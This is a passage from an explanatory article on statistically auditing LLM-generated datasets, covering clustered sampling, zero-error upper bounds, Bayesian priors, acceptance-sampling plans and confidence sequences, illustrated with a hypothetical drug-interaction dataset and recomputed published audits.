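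The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. If reviewers check m records per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) derives the formula from the variance of a sum. If m variables each have variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, their sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². If the variables were independent, the variance would be mσ². Dividing the first variance by the second gives the formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. When clusters differ in size, m can be the average size or, more cautiously, the largest, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

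Dividing the number of checked records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. For 100 checked records it would be:

| Design | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches, 1 record each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 batches, 2 records each | 91 | 77 | 50 |
| 20 batches, 5 records each | 71 | 45 | 20 |
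| 10 batches, 10 records each | 53 | 27 | 10 |

In education, most values of ρ are between 0 and 0.20. Figures in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) show that language-model results can be more strongly correlated. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, the standard error of a model's score was 1.88 times as large when Miller allowed for the grouping of answers by question. This implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers gave an estimate about as precise as 700 independent answers would. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error roughly tripled, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10 percent.

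This correction is necessary if the company draws batches and then records within them. If it instead draws 100 records at random from all 20,000, the usual formulas for a simple random sample apply to the frozen dataset, even if all its errors are in three batches. As CMS points out, correlation between units in the population does not make the sampling dependent. The correction also matters for claims about data that the same pipeline might produce later, since the existing batches are then a sample of what the pipeline could produce.

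A sample without errors also can't be used to estimate ρ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole clusters from the data. If the data contain no errors, no resample will either, and the margin of error will misleadingly be zero. The company would have to assume a value of ρ, so it would be simpler to draw the records individually, or to take one from each of 100 randomly chosen batches.

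### When to draw the sample

The company should draw the sample after the last change to the dataset. Suppose the pharmacists check 100 of 20,000 drafts and find ten wrong, and software then removes 2,000 drafts. If the true error rate was 10 percent, the rate in the released data could be anywhere from zero, if the software removed only bad drafts, to 11 percent, if it removed only good ones. If nobody used the pharmacists' verdicts to adjust the software, the company can still use the earlier checks, because the sampled drafts that remain, probably about 90, are a random sample of the released data.

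A sample used to improve the prompt can't also be used to measure the result. If the pharmacists find outdated advice in eight records, and the company rewrites the prompt and regenerates everything, the original error rate applies only to the old data. The company needs a fresh sample, not new versions of the same 100 records, because it wrote the new prompt with those records' faults in mind. The number of rounds of revision and checking affects the acceptance rule.

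Correcting only the sampled records leaves most of the errors in the dataset. In the HIV example, the company could fix the seven records that the pharmacists rejected and announce that all 100 are now correct, but about 358 of the estimated 365 bad records would remain. *Governance by Evidence* handled its errors more usefully, multiplying one of its automated counts by about 0.415 after the audit. This kind of adjustment can correct a total but not the individual records, and a model learns from individual records. For training data, it is better to trace each error to its cause, repair every record that the cause affected, and then draw a new sample.

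### MIMIC-Note-Extract

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues describe one of the more careful published checks in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026). They converted 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for the simplest of the 16 sections in each summary and LLMs for the more complicated ones. They froze the pipeline before the final validation and did not correct the extractions they reviewed, so the reviewed data had gone through the same process as the rest.

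The team calculated a sample size for each of ten discharge summary sections, assuming 80 percent accuracy and aiming for a margin of error of 6 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06², or 171 cases per section. Three doctors shared the work, and two of them independently reviewed 50 of the 171. In all, they made 13,744 decisions about single items, such as one medicine in a list. Because the sampling unit was a section and the doctors had the source text, they could also find items the model had left out. These omissions made up about half of the errors they recorded.

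Accuracy per item ranged from 92.2 to 99.8 percent, with margins of error from 0.32 to 3.81 points. The researchers calculated the margins by resampling whole cases. For physical examinations, accuracy was 95.2 percent with a margin of 1.83 points, about the margin that 520 independent decisions would give. Treating the roughly 3,700 decisions in that section as independent would have given a margin of about 0.7 points.

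The headline accuracy of more than 92 percent is per item, and accuracy per case is sometimes much lower. For past medical history, 95.2 percent of items were correct but only 72.8 percent of cases. The researchers report both figures and regard the lower one as a conservative bound. They also excluded ambiguous items from the calculation, including 24 percent of the items in the discharge medications section. Counting those as failures, as the checklist for the drug data does with "cannot tell", would reduce accuracy there from 97 to about 74 percent. That would probably be too harsh, because many of the ambiguities came from one doctor who was stricter about flagging incomplete notes.

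The description of the validation does not make it fully clear which population the sample represents. It does not explain how the team chose the 171 cases, although the sample-size formula assumes a random draw. The doctors also did not review extractions made by fixed rules, which handled 99.1 percent of the cases in the allergies section. If the exclusion covered that section too, its 99.8 percent accuracy applies to less than 1 percent of its cases.

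The doctors compared the model's extractions side by side with the source text. This is dependent verification, so the accuracy figures may be too high if seeing the extractions made the doctors more inclined to agree with them. Agreement between two doctors doesn't rule this out, since both saw the same extraction. In *Governance by Evidence*, by contrast, the reviewer saw the source material but not the AI's labels or its reasons for them.

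## What a sample with no errors shows

Suppose the drug-data company has followed all these steps and the two pharmacists have passed all 100 records in the sample. We will assume for now that the pharmacists catch every faulty record. The rest of the dataset may still contain errors, because a dataset with a low error rate will often yield a sample with none. But the clean sample limits how high the error rate can plausibly be.

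### The exact bound and the rule of three

If a share p of the records is faulty, one randomly drawn record is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all correct with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of the records are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors (0.99^100 = 0.37). The chance falls to 13 percent if 2 percent are faulty, and to 0.6 percent if 5 percent are. A sample of 100 with no errors would therefore be very surprising at an error rate of 5 percent, but not at 1 percent.

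The upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5 percent. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 clean records, the bound is 2.95 percent, or about 590 faulty records in 20,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same formula for critical errors, such as a wrong amount on an invoice. The bound never reaches zero, however many clean records a team collects.

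The rule of three gives an approximate bound of 3/n, which is easy to work out mentally. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. The paper gave it for samples of more than 30 because the approximation is less accurate for smaller ones, as the table shows.

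| Clean records | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Faulty records at the exact bound, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 percent | 30 percent | 5,180 |
| 20 | 13.9 percent | 15 percent | 2,780 |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 10 percent | 1,900 |
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 6 percent | 1,160 |
| 100 | 2.95 percent | 3 percent | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1 percent | 200 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 20 |

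A team needs about ten times as many error-free records to cut the bound to a tenth. Checking 2,995 records at five minutes each would take a pharmacist about 250 hours.

Statistical software may report a higher figure than this table. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains why. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of missing the true error rate at each end, but an error rate can't fall below zero, so with a clean sample only the upper end can be wrong. The interval therefore has 97.5 percent confidence, and for 100 clean records it extends to 3.6 percent. Both figures are valid, but anyone comparing two audits should use the same convention for both.

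The formula also assumes that the draws are independent and that the team fixed the sample size in advance. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent trials, so for clustered samples n should be the effective sample size. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) give the second condition in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, where they use the same bound to audit false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. Suppose the company had been ready to draw a fresh 100 records after every failure and publish the first clean sample. With an error rate of 2.95 percent, it would have had a 40 percent chance of getting one within ten tries.

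### When the dataset is small

The formula treats every draw as if it came from an unlimited supply of records. In practice, the pharmacists never check the same record twice, so each correct record they draw leaves slightly fewer correct ones behind. The hypergeometric distribution allows for this. If D of N records are faulty, then

probability of a clean sample = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper bound is the largest D for which this probability is still at least 5 percent. For 100 clean records out of 20,000, it is 588 instead of 590, a difference the company can ignore.

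The difference matters when the sample is a large part of the population. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* considers a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, an inspector would have to swab 63 animals for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one infection. The simpler formula gives 99.

If the pharmacists checked 200 of the 400 HIV records in the company's dataset and found no errors, the upper bound would be four faulty records, or 1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent from the simpler formula. If they checked all 400 and found no errors, the bound would be zero, but certainty would still require perfect reviewers. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about animal disease, where proving that a population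 is free of infection would require a perfect test on every animal.

### Why the textbook margin of error is zero

The best-known margin of error for a proportion comes from the normal distribution. If the error rate in the sample is r, the 95 percent interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

When a sample has no errors, r is 0, so the margin is also 0. This formula would give the company an error rate of "0 percent, plus or minus 0" whether it checked ten records or 10,000.

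Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise the use of this interval for small tests of language models. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. That figure is an average over accuracies from 0 to 100 percent, and the interval does much worse near the ends of the range. If 1 percent of a dataset is faulty, 37 percent of samples of 100 will contain no faulty items, and the interval calculated from any of those samples will exclude the true rate.

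Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the conditions textbooks often give for using the interval safely are misleading. They recommended other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact method used in this section somewhat too cautious. For 100 records with no errors, the choice hardly matters because the two-sided versions of all three have upper limits between 3.6 and 3.7 percent.

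### Why 199 out of 200 is better than 100 out of 100

Imagine a second company that sells a similar dataset. Its pharmacists checked 200 records and rejected one, for a pass rate of 99.5 percent. When a sample contains errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would have a probability of 5 percent. For one error in 200, the equation is

(1 − p)^200 + 200p(1 − p)^199 = 0.05,

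and its solution is 2.35 percent. In a dataset of 20,000, that is 470 faulty records, against 590 for the company with the perfect score. A buyer who compared only the pass rates would prefer the dataset with the weaker evidence.

The rule of three is little help with this comparison, because it covers only samples with no errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people may then use a different method for each sample. A buyer might use the rule's 3/100 for the first company and the plain error rate of 1/200 for the second, and conclude that the first dataset could have six times the error rate. That exaggerates the second company's advantage, because it compares a worst case for the first company with a best estimate for the second.

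The one rejected record proves that the second company's dataset contained an error, while the first company can still claim that its own has none. This difference matters little, because hardly anyone would expect 20,000 LLM-written records to be flawless. The rejection also shows that the second company's pharmacists were able to reject a record, and it gives the company an error whose cause it can investigate.

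### What the bound means

A bound of 2.95 percent means that if the error rate were any higher, fewer than 5 percent of random samples of 100 would be clean. The bound describes how often the method would mislead people. Mandap and colleagues stress that it is not a probability for the true rate or a forecast that no errors will turn up. So the company can't say that its data are 95 percent likely to be clean, or even that the error rate is 95 percent likely to be below 2.95 percent.

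*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever, a disease of pigs, on an island in Timor-Leste. The survey planned to take 29 random samples from a population of 5,000. If 10 percent of the population were diseased, the probability that all 29 would be negative is 0.05. The paper wrongly gives this figure as the probability that the population is diseased at that prevalence if all 29 are negative. That probability also depends on what was known beforehand, such as whether the disease had reached neighbouring islands. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* uses the safer wording that an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the prevalence is below the stated level.

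If 590 records were faulty, a clean sample would be just implausible by the usual standard, but 590 is not an estimate of how many are faulty. Lower numbers fit the clean sample better. With 138 faulty records, half of all samples of 100 would be clean, and with none, all of them would be.

The 2.95 percent bound applies to the dataset as a whole. For the HIV records alone, the bound would be 78 percent, because the sample contains only two of them on average. The 2.95 percent bound does hold for every field at once, since under the veto rule no field can have a higher error rate than the records do.

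These figures count only errors that the reviewers would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. If the pharmacists catch only half of the faulty records, the bound roughly doubles.

### Taking earlier knowledge into account

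A buyer would probably still like to know how likely the error rate is to be below some level. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but only if the buyer first states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the error rate before the check. A common choice is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is roughly equivalent to having already seen a faulty records among a + b. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the rule for updating it. After x faulty records in a sample of n, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so

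mean error rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Beta(5, 95) is the prior of someone who has already seen five faulty records among 100 similar ones. That seems reasonable for LLM-written data, given that the checks described earlier found errors in 4 percent of *MeDIC*'s label sections and 9 percent of the analog-circuit records. After 100 passes, the two priors give these results:

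| Prior | Mean before the check | Mean after the check | 95 percent likely to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50 percent | 0.98 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

From the same clean sample, one buyer would therefore estimate about 200 faulty records and the other about 500. With the uniform prior, the Bayesian limit is almost the same as the upper bound, which may be why people so often read the bound as a probability. With the Beta(5, 95) prior, there is only a 70 percent chance that the error rate is below 2.95 percent.

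Winkler and colleagues object to the uniform prior because it assigns half of its probability to error rates above 50 percent, which few people would believe of any real dataset. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give quite different answers when a sample contains no errors. One of them, Beta(0.5, 0.5), would put the mean error rate at 0.5 percent, half of what the uniform prior gives. A developer who uses a Bayesian figure should therefore publish the prior with it.

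Earlier knowledge can also make a clean sample more reassuring. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on scans, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the risk of such a reaction. But the older agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and with a prior based on that experience, the new agent's risk is 95 percent likely to be below 0.11 percent. The drug-data company could make a similar argument if it had already audited thousands of records from the same pipeline, but not if it were simply confident in the model.

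A sample with no errors does not make it likely that the whole dataset is free of errors. Under the uniform prior, the probability that all of the remaining 19,900 records are correct is 101/20,001, or about 0.5 percent. Under Beta(5, 95), it is practically zero.

Using the upper bound as the error rate in a calculation can make a risk look smaller, even though it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues give an example from Smith's own family. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2 percent if the test's false-positive rate was taken to be the upper bound from the rule of three, and about 5 percent if it was taken to be the Bayesian mean. For the drug data, the mean is better for estimating how many faulty records to expect, and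 the upper bound is better for deciding whether the worst plausible case is tolerable.

### Recomputing two published audits

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin et al., 2026) trained AI agents to research questions on the web, using tasks written entirely by models. Each task has a question, a rubric and a worked example for the agent to imitate, and tasks with checkable answers also have a program that scores them. Ten annotators checked 100 of the tasks with checkable answers, drawn at random from the final fine-tuning data. Checking one task could take more than an hour, because it might have over 100 rubric items and 2,000 lines of scoring code. Five annotators checked 100 other tasks, which call for an open-ended report.

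| Criterion | Pass rate | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer of the worked example is correct | 100 percent | 2.95 percent |
| Rubric is sound | 99 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Question is clear and matches the rubric | 99 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Scoring program matches the rubric and task | 97 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Open-ended: task is clear | 98 percent | 6.2 percent |
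| Open-ended: rubric is sound | 96 percent | 8.9 percent |
| Open-ended: report is correct and well written | 98 percent | 6.2 percent |

The 100 percent in the first row applies to only one criterion, though a reader could easily mistake it for the pass rate of the whole dataset. Under a veto rule, three or four of the 100 checkable tasks would have failed, depending on whether two of the faults were in the same task. That would give a pass rate of 97 or 96 percent, with an upper bound on the failure rate of 7.6 or 8.9 percent, respectively.

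The perfect score for final answers is also less surprising given how the examples were selected. Xie and colleagues had kept a worked example only if the scoring program gave its answer full marks, which removed most wrong answers before the annotators started. When the researchers compared 110 of the program's judgments with people's, it was wrong twice, both times by accepting a wrong answer. If 2 in 110 of the remaining answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no wrong answers 16 percent of the time. The training data may well include some wrong answers that the audit missed.

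Even so, this is stronger evidence than the pharmacists' perfect score, because the QUEST annotators found faults under the other criteria, including a question that left out a requirement listed in its rubric.

Bouras (2026), in *CrossTrace*, presents 1,389 records of scientific reasoning that an LLM extracted from research papers. Each record breaks a paper's argument into three to six steps, with a quotation to support each one. Bouras reviewed a random sample of 150 records, stratified by field, and found no fabricated step among their 678 steps. The upper bound depends on what we count:

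- By step, 678 clean checks give a bound of 0.44 percent, or about 28 of the roughly 6,300 steps in the dataset.
- By record, 150 clean checks give 1.98 percent. The sample is 11 percent of the dataset, so the hypergeometric version is worth using, and it lowers the bound to 25 records, or 1.8 percent.

The bound by step is valid only if steps are independent. This is doubtful because the model extracted all the steps in a record from the same paper in a single pass, and could easily invent several if it misinterpreted the paper. The bound by record is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on how errors cluster within records. The sample establishes little about smaller groups. Only 29 of the 150 records came from interdisciplinary work, and for these the simple formula gives a bound of almost 10 percent.

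Bouras was the only reviewer and used an automated procedure to help check the data. According to the paper, the results may be affected by confirmation bias, and a larger sample would not have removed that risk. The sample was also free only of the worst kind of error. In the same review, Bouras rated 41 percent of the supporting quotations as only partly accurate, in some cases because the software had matched them to the paper only approximately. Under a stricter definition of an error, the sample would have contained many.

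### What a small clean sample is good for

Checking 30 or 100 records is still worthwhile because a small sample is very likely to reveal a high error rate. The table shows the probability that a random sample contains no errors at different error rates.

| Error rate | 10 records | 30 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 0.1 percent | almost 0 |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 4 percent | almost 0 |
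| 5 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 55 percent | 13 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent |

Thirty clean records make an error rate of 10 percent unlikely, which is why the swine fever survey needed only 29 samples. Many of the faults an LLM pipeline can introduce are at least that common, such as a template that swaps the two drugs or a prompt that makes the model leave out the advice. If 23.9 percent of TACRED's labels were wrong, as a third team estimated, only about 1 in 3,600 random samples of 30 labels would have been clean. A pharmacist could check 30 of the drug records in two and a half hours, so it makes sense to do that before paying for a full audit.

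Small samples are much worse at telling a good dataset from a slightly better one than from a bad one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for safety tests in which an AI model produces no harmful output, measuring the strength of a clean result by how much more probable it is under one failure rate than under another. By this measure, 30 clean records favour an error rate of 1 percent over 10 percent by a factor of 17, but 100 clean records favour 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of only 1.7. Kaur calculates that raising that factor to 2 takes 138 clean trials and raising it to 10 takes 458. In the company's dataset, the difference between 0.5 and 1 percent is 100 faulty drug-interaction records, and the pharmacists' sample can barely distinguish between the two rates.

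## Choosing the sample size and the rule for acceptance

The company chose a round number, 100 records, and only afterwards worked out what finding no errors in a sample of that size shows. It could instead have started from the decision it had to make and worked back to the sample size.

### Two error rates and two mistakes

The company first has to choose an error rate that it would accept and one that it would not. Suppose it would release the dataset with 1 percent of records wrong (200 of 20,000) but not with 5 percent (1,000). If it rejects a dataset with 1 percent wrong, it pays to regenerate and recheck data that were good enough. If it accepts one with 5 percent wrong, it trains a model on 1,000 bad records. A sample can't rule out either mistake, so the company has to decide how much risk of each it will accept.

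The US military originally used acceptance sampling to judge deliveries of equipment. In this method, the producer's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting a batch with the acceptable error rate, and the consumer's risk, β, is the probability of accepting a batch with the unacceptable one. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* recommends an α below 0.05 where rejecting good batches is costly and a β below 0.10 where faulty items are costly. The examples here use α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 and assume that reviewers notice every error.

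### Finding a single-sample plan

A single-sample plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Reviewers check n records, and the company accepts the dataset if at most c of them are wrong. If a share p of the records is wrong, then

probability of acceptance = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to c.

According to NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, people either look up n and c in standard tables or fix two points on the curve of this probability and solve for them. Klie and colleagues describe a search that does the second:

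1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest n at which a dataset with the acceptable error rate still passes with a probability of at least 1 − α.
3. Find the smallest n at which a dataset with the unacceptable error rate passes with a probability of at most β.
4. If the n from step 3 is no larger than the n from step 2, use it, with the current c.
5. Otherwise, raise c by one and return to step 2.

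For the company's two error rates, the search ends at the fourth attempt:

| Errors allowed (c) | Largest n that protects good data | Smallest n that stops bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

The pharmacists should therefore check 132 records, which takes 11 hours at five minutes each, and the company should accept the dataset if they find no more than three errors. Because a mistake about a drug interaction could harm a patient, the company might prefer a consumer's risk of 5 percent. The pharmacists would then need to check 181 records, and the company would accept up to four errors.

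### Accepting only a clean sample

Many teams would be uncomfortable releasing medical data after finding three errors in a sample. They can instead accept the data only if the sample has no errors. With this rule, a sample of 59 records is enough to keep the consumer's risk just under 5 percent, since 0.95^59 is 0.048. The table compares the chances of acceptance under this rule with 59 records, the same rule with 100 records, and the plan above.

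| True error rate | 59 records, no errors allowed | 100 records, no errors allowed | 132 records, up to 3 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 74 percent | 61 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 37 percent | 96 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent | 13 percent | 73 percent |
| 3 percent | 17 percent | 5 percent | 44 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 0.6 percent | 10 percent |

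The zero-error rule requires little checking and rejects bad datasets, but it also rejects nearly half of those with an error rate of 1 percent, which the company had said it would accept. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the dataset could contain no more than about 17 bad records. With a larger sample, the rule would reject even more datasets with acceptable error rates. A team that expects a good dataset to fail also has a reason to excuse a borderline error, or to draw another sample in the hope that it passes.

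The rule makes more sense when a failure leads to repair instead of rejection. In *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn Chinese court documents into questions about compensation, such as how much an injured worker is owed. Three reviewers with legal training then checked and corrected the material. For the final audit, the team drew 50 random examples from each of three datasets of 2,246, 968 and 494 examples. Any error in a sample triggered a full recheck of that dataset.

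A dataset with 2 percent errors would pass this audit about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50), so a pass is weak evidence that a dataset is nearly free of errors. But false alarms do little harm here, because they only cost the reviewers time. The policy also limits the errors that remain on average. If a full recheck removes every error, then an initial error rate of p leaves an average of

p × (1 − p)^50.

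This peaks at 0.73 percent, when p is about 2 percent, because datasets with many errors nearly always fail and get repaired, and those with few errors have little to repair. The limit applies to the average over many datasets. A single dataset that passes with 2 percent errors keeps nearly all of them.

### What the consumer's risk does not mean

A consumer's risk of 10 percent means that a bad dataset has a 10 percent chance of being accepted. The chance that an accepted dataset is bad can be higher or lower than that, because it also depends on how common bad datasets are.

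Suppose 100 companies each apply the 132-record plan to one dataset, and 90 of the datasets are good, with 1 percent errors, while ten are bad, with 5 percent. About 86 of the good datasets and one of the bad ones will pass, so roughly 1 percent of the accepted datasets are bad. If instead 90 of the datasets are bad and ten are good, about nine bad ones and between nine and ten good ones will pass. Nearly half of the accepted datasets are then bad, although the plan and its risks are the same.

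The meaning of β is easy to get wrong. Klie and colleagues write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". Taken literally, this wrongly implies that a stricter plan, with a smaller β, makes accepted data less likely to be good.

### Double and sequential plans

Under a single-sample plan, the pharmacists must check all 132 records even if the first 100 have no errors. Double and sequential plans can reduce this work because they allow a decision before the full sample has been checked.

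In a double plan, reviewers first check a smaller sample and draw a second one only if the result is unclear. For example, the pharmacists could check 88 records. The company would accept the dataset if they found at most one error and reject it if they found five or more. If they found two, three or four, they would check another 88 records, and the company would accept the dataset if the two samples together contained at most four errors. This plan accepts 97 percent of datasets with a 1 percent error rate and 9.5 percent of those with a 5 percent error rate, so it is slightly better than the single plan in both cases.

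If 1 percent of the records have errors, the pharmacists would check 107 records on average instead of 132. If 3 percent have errors, they would check 143 on average, because they would usually need the second sample. They can avoid some of that work by stopping as soon as they find the fifth error, which is called curtailment.

Under a sequential plan, reviewers can decide after every record. They divide the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable error rate by their probability at the acceptable rate, then accept if the ratio is low enough or reject if it is high enough. For the company's two error rates and risks, the pharmacists would accept after 55 records with no errors, or after 95 records with one error. They would reject if the second error came within the first nine records, the third within the first 49, or the fourth within the first 90.

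If the true rate lies between the two, a sequential check can take a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its acceptance number, which here allows at most three errors in 132. With this limit, a dataset with 1 percent errors would take about 80 checks on average.

### Deciding can take fewer checks than estimating

The same researchers found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50 percent fewer inspections than estimating the error rate. They simulated checks on IMDB, a dataset of 24,799 texts labelled as positive or negative, about 2 percent of them wrongly. These are the numbers of records that each method required, averaged over 1,000 runs:

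| Method | Strict settings | Relaxed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the error rate | 992 | 260 |
| Single plan | 682 | 305 |
| Sequential plan, cut off at the single plan's size | 462 | 155 |

The strict settings used acceptable and unacceptable rates of 1 and 3 percent and required the estimate to be within 1 percentage point. The relaxed settings used rates of 2 and 5 percent and a margin of 2 points. The sequential plan saved 53 percent of the checks under the strict settings and 40 percent under the relaxed settings, but the single plan needed more checks than estimation under the relaxed settings. So the largest savings came from stopping early. These savings are approximate because the plan sizes don't quite match the risks that the paper states.

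The savings can be much larger when the data are clearly bad. On CoNLL 2003, where 6.4 percent of the sentences contain an error, the strict sequential plan required checking 92 sentences on average to reach a decision, compared with 585 for the single plan.

These savings mean giving up a precise error rate, so a company whose buyers will want one should plan from the start to estimate it.

### Checking fresh samples until one is clean

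Some teams check a sample, fix the errors they find, and draw another sample, repeating this until a sample has no errors. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, used this procedure for MACE, a test set of 12,000 factual questions. In each round they drew 50 random entries from each subject area. When they found an error, they reviewed all entries with the same relation or subject category. They stopped once a full round was free of errors, which took two rounds.

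Like redrawing until a sample is fit to publish, this procedure gives bad data several chances to pass. If 3 percent of a dataset is wrong, a sample of 50 is clean 22 percent of the time. If nothing changes between rounds, then

probability of at least one clean round in five = 1 − (1 − 0.97^50)^5 = 71 percent.

A report that mentions only the last round would look the same as a report of one planned check that happened to be clean.

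Repairs between rounds make a clean round more likely because they leave fewer errors. If the team corrects only the sampled errors, the 71 percent figure is still about right. If each round of repairs instead halves the error rate, starting from 3 percent, there is still a 59 percent chance that the team stops in the first or second round, with at least 1.5 percent of the records wrong.

MACE was better protected than this example because every subject area had to be clean in the same round. With at least 250 entries per round and a constant error rate of 3 percent, fewer than 1 round in 1,000 would be clean. The broad review after each error was also a sensible way to repair the data. For a single subject area, though, the final round included only 50 entries, and all 50 could plausibly be clean even if the area's error rate were almost 6 percent.

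A team that wants several attempts can set a maximum number and divide the consumer's risk between them. A dataset with a constant 5 percent of errors has a 22 percent chance of passing at least one of five rounds of 59 records. To keep the overall risk to 5 percent, the team can allow 1 percent per round, which requires 90 clean records instead of 59. The 5 percent limit holds whatever the team repairs between rounds, as long as every sample is fresh.

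### Confidence sequences

The pharmacists may also want to check their results as they go and stop once the answer is clear. The guarantee of an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval applies only to a sample size chosen in advance. If they recalculate the interval after every record and stop when they like the result, the chance that it misses the true value rises above 5 percent. They can stop at any point if they instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each record, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value.

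One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets on each record at odds that would be fair if a certain error rate were true. Take an error rate of 5 percent and a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets half of it each time that the next record is correct. A correct record multiplies the money by 39/38, or about 1.026, and a wrong record halves it. At an error rate of 5 percent these gains and losses balance:

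0.95 × 39/38 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 1.

A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. So if the money reaches 20 dollars, the pharmacists can reject an error rate of 5 percent or more with at most a 5 percent risk of being wrong, no matter how often they checked the results. The money reaches 20 dollars after 116 records if none has an error, 144 if one does, or 171 if two do. Staking everything on each record would take only 59 clean records, but a single error would lose all the money. A confidence sequence repeats this kind of test for every possible error rate, betting in both directions, and keeps the rates that no bet has ruled out.

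Early confidence sequences could require many checks. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a more efficient one, partly to verify wildlife records that determine conservation payments to landowners. They tested it on 33,403 labelled camera-trap records from Kenya. Estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5 percent confidence took a median of 603 expert checks with their method, compared with 4,021 with an earlier one.

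Their method predicts how often each label is wrong, checks more records from the groups where its predictions are least certain, and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. But most of the improvement came from the better statistics, since the same method needed only 814 checks even when it chose records at random. On CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL 2003 in which 1.2 percent of the original word labels turned out to be wrong, the two versions needed 281 and 293 checks.

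With the textbook interval, an auditor who knew CleanCoNLL's true error rate in advance would need only 119 checks. But about a quarter of samples that small would contain no errors, and the formula would then give a margin of error of zero.

Lin and colleagues also estimated species diversity in the Kenyan data with a Bayesian method that has no guarantee for early stopping. With targeted sampling, it needed a median of 250 checks, and its interval contained the true value when checking stopped in 96 of 100 runs. But the interval was right every time the researchers looked in only 71 runs, so an auditor with a different stopping rule could have ended with a wrong interval much more often.

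### Checking everything

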